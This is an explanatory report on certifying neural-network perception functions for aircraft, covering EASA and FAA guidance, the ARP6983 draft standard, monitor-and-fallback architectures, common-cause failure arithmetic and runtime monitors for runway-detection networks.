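Before training, the team records the network's design, its starting weights, the measure of error that training will reduce, and the results that would count as success. The success criteria should reflect what matters for the aircraft's safety. For example, the safety assessment needs to know how often the runway network's output exceeds a 4-metre limit and for how many images in a row, but the network's published scores do not show either.

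After training, the team verifies the model for performance, generalisation and robustness. The difference between a network's error on its training data and on new data is the generalisation gap:

**expected error rate on new images = error rate on training images + generalisation gap**

If 1 per cent of outputs for training images are outside the limit, and the rate for new images may be up to 0.5 percentage points higher, the safety assessment should assume 1.5 per cent. EASA wants the applicant to build such a margin into the performance requirements. Mathematical limits on the difference between the two rates are often too loose to be useful for large networks, so in practice the estimate depends heavily on the qualification set. The estimate holds only if that set resembles what the cameras will record in service.

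#### Moving the model to the aircraft's computer

The verified model usually has to be changed before it can run on the aircraft's computer. The computer may store numbers less precisely, and engineers may simplify the calculation to make it faster. The resulting version, called the inference model, can therefore produce different outputs from the verified one.

Suppose the engineers store each number as one of 256 values. If the sideways distance runs from 10 metres left to 10 metres right, the output moves in steps of about 8 centimetres, which is harmless against a limit of 4 metres. The effects of rounding inside the network are harder to predict, because small differences can grow from layer to layer. The team runs the same images through the original and rounded versions and checks that the outputs agree within a stated limit. It then measures performance again on the target computer,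 connected to the real cameras, and confirms that each result arrives in time, which at ten images a second means within a tenth of a second at most.

#### Independent verification

Finally, people independent of the developers review the data and the learning process. They check that the images covered the ODD, that the data sets stayed separate, that the labels were accurate and that the team recorded every change. They also confirm that the evidence addresses each requirement. This review matters more than for conventional software, because reading the weights could not reveal that a thousand images had the wrong label.

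### When the evidence is incomplete

The network will sometimes be wrong for reasons nobody can explain, even if the team completes every step. EASA generally expects a system with a neural network to carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. EASA keeps the ordinary safety assessment and adds analysis of how the network can fail, inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD), and sources of uncertainty.

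The EASA guidance divides uncertainty into two kinds because they need different treatment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance when the training set has no examples of wet runways, and the applicant can reduce it by adding the right data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise in poor light. It can't be eliminated, so the applicant has to reduce it as far as practical and allow for the rest in the safety assessment.

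It can be hard to tell whether a network needs more training data or more detailed input. The runway network, for example, still did worse at night after training on night images. More night images might help, or a picture of 128 brightness values may contain too little information in the dark. The team would have to try more data and larger images to find out.

EASA expects the applicant to detect when inputs leave the ODD, which it acknowledges is much harder for images than for a few simple readings. It also expects the system to record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

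EASA accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective for assurance and explanation. Other measures, known as "safety risk mitigation", may then have to deal with the residual risk. The applicant might add an independent check on the output or restrict the system to wider runways. Each measure has to address the particular gap. For example, a check for impossible values would not make up for a training set without wet runways. Mitigation also does not lift the limit at level C.

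The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their processing. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks that process images. The objection is strongest when nothing else on the aircraft can check the network's output. If an independent source of position exists, engineers can limit the harm from a wrong output without knowing what caused it.

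### Where the European rules stand

Issue 2 is guidance that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. On 3 June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 3, which adds Level 3 systems and other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. Developers of the pilotless version of the runway system can now refer to some draft guidance on advanced automation, but the draft does not authorise the system's certification.

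The binding rules will come through a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told Halldale that the proposal limits criticality at first, prohibits safety-related systems from learning in service, and requires data sets to be independent of each other.

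Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, from Unmanned Airspace, reported that EASA had planned it for 2026. The second proposal matters more to the maker of a landing system, because the terms of reference for the work include changes to the certification specifications, the detailed European requirements for aircraft. Until both proposals are final, an applicant can use the first to anticipate what EASA will want, but needs the agency's agreement on what applies to the project.

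### The American approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from projects before writing general guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, it encourages companies to start with less critical systems, such as functions whose failure would be minor, and proposes gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones. The FAA says level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control, because fewer people are at risk.

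Once several projects have produced similar issue papers, the FAA plans to turn them into policy for particular uses. It scheduled the first such papers for early 2026 but gave no date for an advisory circular. It thought US and other authorities might share methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA notes in its roadmap that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour. It suggests stress testing the network extensively, then running more tests on the system and the aircraft. It is also exploring the Overarching Properties, an alternative basis for approval that does not depend on tracing each requirement to code.

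A research report for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reaches a similar view. It reviews verification methods and runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can switch the aircraft to a trusted fallback. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and concludes that safety-critical use will need significant advances in both. The report came out in June 2026, but the research ended in September 2024.

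Although their documents make them seem further apart, EASA and the FAA both want frozen networks, low-criticality uses first and early contact with applicants. EASA publishes a long list of objectives in advance, so a company can plan its data collection before it has a project, but some objectives have no accepted method for meeting them yet. The FAA's approach lets the evidence fit the product, but its roadmap describes uncertainty about acceptable methods as a barrier to bringing products to market.

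EASA and the FAA also disagree about the human role. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and gives a virtual co-pilot as an example of Level 2B. The FAA insists that a program can never be a co-pilot, because such language blurs who is responsible. It holds the designer accountable. EASA asks for an ethics assessment, which the FAA leaves outside its roadmap. A company that wants approval from both agencies could use one set of test data but would have to describe the pilot's role in two ways.

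### The industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It would fill the gap between ARP4754B and DO-178C without replacing either. According to their presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. A team may not use it if the hazard assessment leads to a level above C, so the level A runway system falls outside this standard too.

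EUROCAE once aimed to publish the standard by 31 December 2025. SAE members sent in about 1,800 comments on a draft, EUROCAE opened its own consultation in August 2025, and the target moved to June 2026. In December 2026 the standard is still unpublished, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027. An applicant who starts now can propose methods from the draft, but should record which version they used and agree with the authority what happens if the final text differs.

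The applicant and the authority need to settle at the start how to count a qualified model's remaining errors. In its draft, the committee treats a deployed model as software, which is qualified if correct and not qualified if incorrect, and it judges correctness by whether performance meets set thresholds. When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants the performance measurements to yield a cautious estimate of how often the component will fail. A network that meets its threshold of 99 per cent is "correct" in the committee's sense, but the remaining 1 per cent still belongs in the risk budget, so the applicant should not assign a qualified model an error rate of zero.

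### Approvals so far

Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's September 2026 paper names a certified aircraft with a learned perception function. The roadmap mentions many applications under review. The closest example it gives of a system already in flight is ACAS X, a collision avoidance system whose designers used machine learning to develop its risk models. ACAS X relies mainly on radio signals from other aircraft, so it offers little precedent for a network that interprets camera images.

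The closest European precedents are research partnerships. EASA worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on a visual landing guidance system and with Boeing on automatic taxiing, and uses both as examples in Issue 2 of its guidance. Both were meant to try out parts of that guidance, and neither is an approval.

A supplier may tell an aircraft maker that a similar network is already flying. The maker should ask whether the aircraft was certified or experimental, which assurance level the network had, and whether the authority relied on its output. An authority can approve a camera display as an optional aid because its failure would not affect safety. That approval is almost no evidence that the network behind the display is accurate enough to steer the aircraft.

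## Choosing the architecture around the network

EASA will not yet accept a network above level C, but in the runway alignment system, losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic failures. An applicant therefore needs an architecture in which a wrong or missing output from the network does not take the aircraft off the runway. Conventional parts then have to meet the level A requirements.

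Engineers call the standard ways of arranging a system's components architectural patterns. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues at BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center reviewed these patterns in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) to find out which still work when one component is a trained network. They start with the single channel, in which the network receives the image and sends its output straight to the autopilot, so the network must meet the whole safety requirement alone. They think this may be acceptable for low-criticality functions but doubt that it is for more critical ones, because there is no accepted method for determining a network's failure rate or demonstrating its assurance.

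### A conventional fallback

The simplest addition is a second, conventionally engineered source of guidance that takes over when the network fails. On the runway, this fallback might follow the radio beam that many airports transmit along the centreline. This pattern supports a claim about loss of function, namely that the aircraft still has steering when the network stops producing output.

A fallback gives much less protection against misleading output, because in the basic pattern the main function has to detect its own failure, shut itself off and alert the fallback. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that perception software can diagnose itself.

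The fallback also has to be good enough for the moment when it takes over. It may match the network's performance or offer only a "limp home" capability. A gyroscope that holds the aircraft's heading for a few seconds would offer only limp-home capability, and in a crosswind it would not keep the aircraft on the runway for the whole landing roll. If the fallback matches the network, a reviewer may fairly ask why the aircraft needs the network. The applicant might answer that many airports have no radio beam, but a fallback that relies on the beam would not work at those airports either.

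### A separate monitor

A monitor receives the network's input, its output or readings from another sensor. If it detects a problem, it disconnects the network's output or marks it as invalid. The safety claim is that misleading output will not reach the autopilot as valid data. A monitor cannot prevent loss of guidance, and every alarm adds to it, so designers usually combine a monitor with a fallback, which is the basis of runtime assurance.

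The monitor's source of information determines which errors it can catch. A monitor that examines only the input may reject an image taken in fog but will miss a wrong answer to a clear image. One that examines only the output can reject a sudden jump of ten metres but will accept a steady, plausible error. A monitor with its own sensor could catch both. Fenn and colleagues cite the objection that the main function will surely have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor. The monitor would then check the network using poorer information.

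Sharing software between the network and its monitor is also a problem. If the monitor uses the same cropped and shrunken image as the network, a cropping error affects both, and the cropping software has to meet the monitor's higher assurance level. Fenn and colleagues prefer to keep the monitor outside the boundary of the perception component.

Two patterns from road vehicles transfer badly to aircraft. One replaces an uncertain value with a worst-case value, for example by assuming that the road is slippery. No single value is safe for steering an aircraft, because the correction for an aircraft left of the centreline is dangerous if the aircraft is on the right. The other pattern enlarges the box that a network draws around an obstacle until the box is certain to contain it, but this guarantee covers only obstacles that the network has detected.

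### When an architecture can lower the assurance level

A monitor or fallback can also reduce the rigour that the network itself needs. Under both ARP4754B and the 2010 edition, a part's DAL depends on what a development mistake in that part could cause. If the mistake could cause a catastrophe by itself, the part needs level A. If a catastrophe would require mistakes in two independent parts, one or both can have a lower level. Under the 2010 rules, one part has to meet level A and the other can be at C, or both can be at B. For a major failure condition, which normally calls for level C, two independent parts can both be at D. Fenn and colleagues worked from the 2010 edition, so a team using ARP4754B should check these levels against the current text.

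Two forms of independence matter:

- **Functional independence** means that the parts perform different functions, so that a mistake in one set of requirements is unlikely to appear in the other.
- **Item development independence** means that engineers built the parts differently, for instance with different hardware, programming languages and teams.

Two networks that detect the painted centreline have item independence at best. If their requirements omit runways where old paint shows beside the new, both may follow the wrong line. A network and a satellite receiver can have functional independence as well, because the receiver uses radio signals and surveyed runway coordinates.

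A missing form of independence limits which levels can be reduced. If two parts share their requirements, the work on those requirements stays at the full level, even if the parts can drop to a lower one. If two different functions run on one computer, the computer stays at the full level.

In a runway system with a monitor and a fallback, a mistake in the network cannot cause either catastrophe by itself. The monitor and the fallback can therefore be at level A and the network at C, which is just inside EASA's limit.

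Whether this division is legitimate for a trained network remains contested. Fenn and colleagues set three conditions for it. The network must meet at least level C, the monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail. They think engineers can meet the last condition by separating the network from the monitor, but they are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two. A team can claim the reduction only once. If the aircraft's designers have already lowered the landing system's level because another system backs it up, the team cannot lower the level again for the network inside it. EASA allows no reduction between parts of the same AI/ML constituent.

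The rule for assigning assurance levels was developed around conventional software, which developers expect to work correctly once it has passed its tests, so a monitor seldom has to step in. A network makes errors in normal service, and its monitor has to catch them repeatedly. The risk budget therefore needs a figure for the share of wrong outputs the monitor will miss, and building the monitor to level A does not establish that figure.

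### Common-cause failure

Independence matters just as much in the arithmetic. Suppose that the network makes a sustained error in one landing in 10,000. One check misses one error in 100, and another misses one in 1,000. If nothing links the error and the two misses, the chance of undetected misleading guidance is:

**10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per landing**

That meets the target for a catastrophic condition. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the errors come from glare, and that glare blinds both checks. Those errors always get through:

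**10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 10⁻⁶ per landing**

The total is therefore at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target. Making both checks ten times better on the other 99 per cent of errors would leave the total almost unchanged.

To bring the glare term down to 10⁻⁹, the team would have to show that glare causes no more than one sustained error in 100,000. The team could not show this by counting, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 300,000 sustained errors, none of them from glare. At one sustained error in 10,000 landings, that would take three billion landings. The team has to remove the shared cause by design instead. If the better check used a satellite receiver, which glare does not affect, it would still miss only one glare error in 1,000. The glare term would fall to 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, and the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is twice the target but within the margin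 that the FAA normally allows.

#### Three identical networks on three cameras

Suppose the three networks in Paul and colleagues' system are copies of one another and the flight management system uses the middle of their three values. This pattern, redundant channels with voting, strongly supports the claim that no single broken camera or computer can mislead the autopilot. If each camera has a 10⁻⁷ chance of failing during the landing roll, the chance that two of the three fail independently is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

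Voting gives no such protection against a gap in the training data. Suppose the training images include no wet runways, one landing in 100 is on a wet runway, and the network makes a sustained error in one in 100 of those landings. If the three copies fail together, the system is wrong in one landing in 10,000, and using ten cameras would not lower that rate. The wing cameras view the runway from different positions, which may sometimes prevent a shared error, but the team would have to measure how often.

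The runway network trained only on morning images has a gap of this kind, and three copies of it would all perform badly on a night landing.

Voting can also suppress a correct answer. If the designers replace one of three cameras with a satellite receiver, sun glare can cause the networks on the other two cameras to make the same error and outvote the receiver. A dissimilar source is more useful as a check that can reject the networks' answer than as one vote in three.

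Three copies of a large network would also typically take too much computing capacity and power, according to Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*. They suggest using a much smaller network to monitor the large one for transient hardware faults.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

If copies share their mistakes, the obvious next step is to train networks that differ. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA Ames tried this with a system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They began with a single network in a low-criticality use.

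#### The level D design

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes three uses for the same network. In the least critical, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway, so a failure is minor and level D is enough. In the next, the system warns the crew about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if they do not react, but the pilot can override it. This use needs level C. In the most critical, the system helps steer an aircraft with no pilot, which needs level A or B.

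The team built the network for the first use. It is based on YOLOv2, a widely used network for finding objects in images. It takes a camera image of 128 by 128 pixels, draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as a mandatory instruction or as information. Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text. The requirements included a precision of at least 95 per cent and a range of 75 metres, but the team chose these numbers arbitrarily.

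No public collection of airport sign images was available, so the team produced about 1,000 with the FlightGear flight simulator and kept 500. It used 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for comparing versions and 30 per cent for testing. It also labelled about 50 real images from sources such as YouTube cockpit videos. A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the box overlapped the true one by more than half. Average precision on the combined test images exceeded 99 per cent.

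That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used the test results to improve the network. The network did worse on the test images at first, so the team examined its failures, added training images, corrected labels and tested again until it passed. The set of real images was also small. Even a perfect score on 50 independent images would be consistent with a true error rate of about 6 per cent.

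Dmitriev and colleagues then compared their work with the 11 development and verification objectives that DO-178C sets at level D. They treated the training images as part of the software's requirements and had people review them. They concluded that a project could meet all the objectives. This was possible largely because level D does not require developers to trace a program's detailed design or measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The aircraft was hypothetical, and the team had no aircraft-level requirements, carried out no formal safety assessment, and tested the network on an ordinary PC without the real camera.

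#### The level C design

Level C does require that tracing and measurement. In the follow-up study, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and a comparator, and argued that each network could stay at level D. The two networks differ in most respects:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, one stage, 19-layer core | Faster R-CNN, two stages, 50-layer core |
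| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Developer | One individual | A different individual |

The comparator passes on the first network's output only if both networks predict the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. The average overlap on the FlightGear test images was 0.66. The study's standard deviation of 0.54 cannot be right, because the maximum for values between 0 and 1 with that average is about 0.47.

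The team set the limit at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, so a safety assessment would still have to show that this limit rejects the dangerous errors. At that limit, two boxes of equal size pass even if they share slightly less than half their area.

The compliance argument covers 23 objectives. The team met 14 directly and addressed 4 on code testing by testing the trained model instead of the finished code. It justified the remaining 5 through the architecture. These include tracing the detailed design to requirements and measuring how fully the tests exercise that design, which nobody can do in the usual way for a network. In place of that evidence, the argument relies on a second network that is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first.

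Independence is therefore the central claim, and the study supports it mainly by listing differences in how the networks were made. Both networks receive images from the same forward-facing camera, so glare or a dirty lens can affect both. Although the study used two simulators, both sets of training images follow one specification and share its gaps. The specification covers morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk but not night, and distances of 10 to 16 metres, although the system's requirements still include signs up to 75 metres away.

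The team also left much of the level C system for later. It had required different electronic hardware for the two networks but tested only the models, and it left out the camera and the code for the aircraft's computer. The study shows how an applicant could organise a level C argument, and it produced two working networks and a comparator. An applicant in Europe would also have to persuade EASA that the networks belong to separate constituents, or develop both to level C.

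#### How often two networks fail on the same image

The overlap figures measure how closely the two networks agree. The safety argument depends on how often both are wrong in the same way, which the study does not report. That rate would have been very hard to measure, because the second network's average precision was 100 per cent on its test images, leaving few errors to compare.

Suppose two networks are each wrong on 1 per cent of images. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on one image in 10,000. If half of each network's errors fall on the same badly lit images, both will be wrong on one image in 200, fifty times as often. Knowing that the networks have different code and different developers is not enough to tell which case applies.

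A team can test whether two networks fail independently by running both on the same labelled images and comparing the number of joint errors with the number expected if they were independent. It should count separately for each difficult condition, such as low sun or worn paint, because an average over mostly easy images can hide a strong correlation in the difficult ones. It should also record whether the wrong answers match, because a comparator will catch errors in opposite directions but will miss them if both networks place the aircraft four metres too far to the left.

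### Channels that use different sensors or methods

Channels that obtain their answers in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies in Avionics*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén sketch such a design for landing in poor visibility. Their "Smart Eye" shows the pilot which runway lights, surfaces and markings it has found, to help the pilot decide whether to continue the descent. One network specialises in lights, mostly using a camera that amplifies faint light, while the other looks for surfaces and markings, mostly using infrared. Either can supply enough information for the decision, so the approach may still be able to continue if unfamiliar weather causes one network to fail.

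The system then compares the position of each detected object with a stored database of the runway's real lights and markings. Forsberg and colleagues claim that the pilot will receive a false reference only if a network makes a mistake and the matching database entry is also corrupt or out of date. They rate that failure as catastrophic because the pilot would follow the false reference with no way to detect the error. They therefore require the networks' position data and the database to come from different sources.

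A stored map is a good check on a network because neither glare nor a training gap can alter it. However, the check can fail even if the database is perfect. If the network mistakes one row of lights for a neighbouring row, the resulting position may be close enough to a real entry to pass. The analysis should include the chance of such a match.

The design also shows that a good check does not ensure availability. Loss of the reference below 100 feet is hazardous, and without duplicate equipment the design missed the target for that loss, even with invented failure rates. Forsberg and colleagues assume a second complete system on standby but have not yet tested the idea.

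Different sensors help less if their data are merged too early. In the earlier landing design from Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, an ordinary camera and two kinds of infrared camera feed software that merges their images for one main network. This combination of cameras may cope better with fog and snow, but an error in the merging software or the network affects everything after it. The design therefore adds a check that finds the edges of the runway by geometry, without a network. Only a small part of the design was built, and its designers concluded that a real implementation would be extremely difficult.

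For the runway alignment system, a satellite receiver with surveyed runway coordinates would offer a similar check. Low sun does not affect the receiver, but it has other weaknesses, such as jamming and survey errors. The receiver must not also supply the network's training labels, because a survey error could then put the same mistake into both channels.

### A network confined to verified cases

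In the last pattern, engineers establish before flight where the network is right, and the system uses something else wherever they cannot confirm that. The best-known example is a version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. The original system uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to look up one of five advisories in a set of tables. The advisories are no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, whereas a current flight management computer may have about half a gigabyte. A set of small networks can reproduce most of the tables in far less space.

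The networks do not reproduce the lookup tables perfectly. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined an early set of 45 networks in closed loop, where each advisory changes the situation the next one responds to, and found that the compression was unsafe.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) keep the table wherever the network might differ from it. They divide the possible situations into boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that the network can give only advice that the table also allows. If the proof fails, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, a check module uses the table if the current situation falls in a stored box, and the network otherwise. The resulting claim is that the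 whole system agrees with the table throughout the verified range. To keep the task manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft at the same height, which left 304,000 boxes.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) published a reproducible version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every point on a grid and stored each point where the two differed.

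| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and stored points | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the real system needs only one answer per second. A better network makes the table smaller, but even with a poor one the answers are correct at every grid point, because the table holds all the exceptions.

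The guarantee covers only the grid points. The turning system's grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average one every nine degrees. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest point and uses that point's answer. Damour and colleagues' proofs cover everything inside a box, which is a stronger result over a narrower range of situations. Christensen and colleagues warn that the full ACAS X systems have far more possible states, so their memory figures can't be used to estimate the size of a certified product.

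This pattern does not lower the assurance level the network must meet. Only one channel provides the answer in any situation, so in Fenn and colleagues' view the arrangement is a single channel and every part must meet the full requirement. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives, including the one on generalisation. That evidence is unusually strong, but EASA's level C limit would still apply.

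Designers cannot apply the method directly to a camera network, because nobody has a table that defines the right answer for every image, as the ACAS Xu table does for every situation. Even the small runway network, with 128 brightness values at 256 levels each, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs, too many to list in a table. The designers of a landing system could still restrict the network to runways and light conditions in which it has passed extensive tests, and use another source of guidance elsewhere. Their safety claim would then rest on statistics, and they would need a reliable way to recognise those conditions in flight.

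### Comparing the patterns

A system with two catastrophic failure conditions will need more than one of these patterns. For the runway alignment system, a reasonable starting point is a network at level C with a dissimilar monitor and a conventional fallback, both at level A.

| Pattern | Hazard covered | Independence needed | Cost in availability | Cost in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fallback | Loss of guidance | No sensor, power supply or software in common with the network | None; availability improves if something detects the network's failure | A second source of guidance, unless the aircraft already has one |
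| Separate monitor | Misleading guidance | Its own information, and no cause that blinds it when the network is wrong | Every alarm, true or false, withdraws guidance | Small if it can use sensors already on board |
| Identical channels with voting | A broken camera or computer | Separate hardware, wiring and power; shared training errors remain | Low; the system survives the loss of one channel | Three cameras and three computers |
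| Dissimilar channels | Misleading guidance, including some errors that copies would share | Different sensors, data and methods, and different requirements where possible | Two channels that disagree leave no trusted answer | High: extra sensors and computers, and a second development programme |
| Network confined to verified cases | Wrong outputs in situations that engineers can check in advance | A correct switch between network and table; no reduction in DAL | None if the table covers every exception; otherwise no guidance outside the verified cases | Little equipment, but possibly a great deal of memory |

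## Building monitors that detect when the network is wrong

A monitor developed to level A will do what its requirements specify, but it protects the aircraft only if those requirements describe the network's dangerous errors. Such requirements are hard to write because the aircraft has no certain source of the right answer in flight. The monitor has to rely on clues such as the operating conditions, the image, the network's internal values, its output or the readings of another sensor. Many monitors look for unfamiliar images on the assumption, which is only partly true, that these are the images a network gets wrong.

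### Unfamiliar images and wrong outputs

A network trained on dry runways may still find the centreline on a wet one, and may misplace it by five metres on a dry runway in good light. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes two properties. An image is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data. It is out of model scope if the network's answer to it is wrong, which depends on the network as well as the image.

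The edge of the training distribution is also vague. In one example, a network correctly classified 94 per cent of ordinary photographs, 80 per cent at twice the brightness, and 55 per cent at three times the brightness. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar brightness would be a matter of judgement.

Guérin and colleagues then worked out how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those, and they tested it on 54 combinations of network and data. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes meant to deceive the network. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, and it did worse on the other images.

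Even the 7 per cent figure makes the detector look better than it is. A network that can only label images as cats or dogs is always wrong about a frog, so every image of a new object counted as an error, and the detector caught them all. A runway camera will rarely record objects so unfamiliar, so a larger share of its network's errors will probably involve familiar images.

An applicant can't rule out misleading guidance reaching the autopilot by showing that the input filter rejects every image unlike the training data, because the network can also be wrong on familiar images. The small runway network did much worse at night even after training on night images. If 40 per cent of sustained errors occur on familiar images, even a perfect filter will miss those errors. With one sustained error in 10,000 landings, undetected misleading guidance would then occur in 4 landings in 100,000, and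 no improvement to the filter could lower that figure.

Out-of-distribution monitors support a narrower claim, that the error rate measured in testing applies to the images the network is used on. Testing measures that rate only for images like those in the test set, and the monitor rejects other images. It also rejects some correct outputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises some existing detectors for raising alarms about harmless changes, because they are built on the assumption that new data always brings more errors.

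### Monitoring the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). It uses no machine learning, so engineers can develop it like any other critical software.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built and flown at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The network it monitors looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. In the tests, a six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people. The operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work, covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and set areas of an airfield. The monitor takes position, speed and tilt from a flight controller,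 subtracts terrain height from satellite altitude to get height above ground, and checks each value against its limits.

The team made twelve flights in October 2022, some deliberately outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
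| Mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

The improvement is large partly because some flights went far outside the ODD. More important for a safety case, the network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins when every condition was within limits. Even a perfect ODD monitor could not detect those errors. Torens and colleagues showed the monitor's results to an operator on the ground but had not yet connected them to the autopilot.

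A runway system could check the aircraft's speed and position, the reported visibility, and the height of the sun, which it can calculate from the date, time and place. It would need other ways to detect worn paint or a dirty lens.

### Monitoring the input image

Some problems are easier to find in the image itself. Torens and colleagues calculate four numbers from each one:

- brightness, the average grey level
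- saturation, the average strength of the colours
- entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are, which stands in for contrast
- edges, the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply

They calculate the same numbers for all the training images, fit a curve to the spread of each number, and set cut-offs where training images become rare. In flight, the monitor can reject an image if any one number lies beyond its cut-off. It can instead combine all four into a single measure called the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers usually vary together, so the monitor can reject an image whose brightness and edges are each ordinary but almost never occur together.

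On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure never rose above 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 on the untaped flights inside the ODD, so a cut-off between those values would have caught every blurred image. Without the edge measure, the monitor would probably have accepted the blurred images. Even with all four measures, it would accept an image of a runway where old centreline paint shows beside the new, because none of the measures would change much.

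Cut-offs reject some ordinary images even in good conditions. If each of the four rejects 1 per cent, together they can reject up to 4 per cent, or 12 of the 300 images in a landing.

### Monitoring the network's internal state

A monitor can also check whether the values inside the network look normal. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply a simple version of this check to a network that draws a box around the runway. They run the network on its training images and record the values in its last layer each time it finds the runway correctly. They sort these records into groups and, for each group, find the smallest and largest number at each position in the layer. In flight, the monitor rejects a detection unless its values all fall within the ranges of at least one group.

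When engineers set the monitor's ranges, they need to record only correct detections, or the monitor will treat the signs of an error as normal. Guérin and colleagues found that one network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out took almost no effort and raised the share of errors caught slightly, from 75 to 77 per cent.

#### Looking for runway features inside the network

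Ranges of internal values mean nothing to a human reviewer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) tries to find internal signals that a reviewer could understand. The network in the study, a vision transformer, locates the four corners of a runway during the approach. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so the researchers used an established algorithm, K-SVD, to find 512 recurring patterns in the lists, called atoms. For most patches, a weighted sum of eight atoms closely reproduces the list.

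The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. The researchers classed an atom as content if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, and as style if it did not. In the typical patches they examined, content atoms matched features such as threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, while style atoms matched textures and rendering effects. About 82 per cent of the weight behind the network's corner estimates fell on content atoms.

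A high score does not show that a network is accurate. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first. How atoms are sorted into content and style also depends on the four sources. If they all show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as content.

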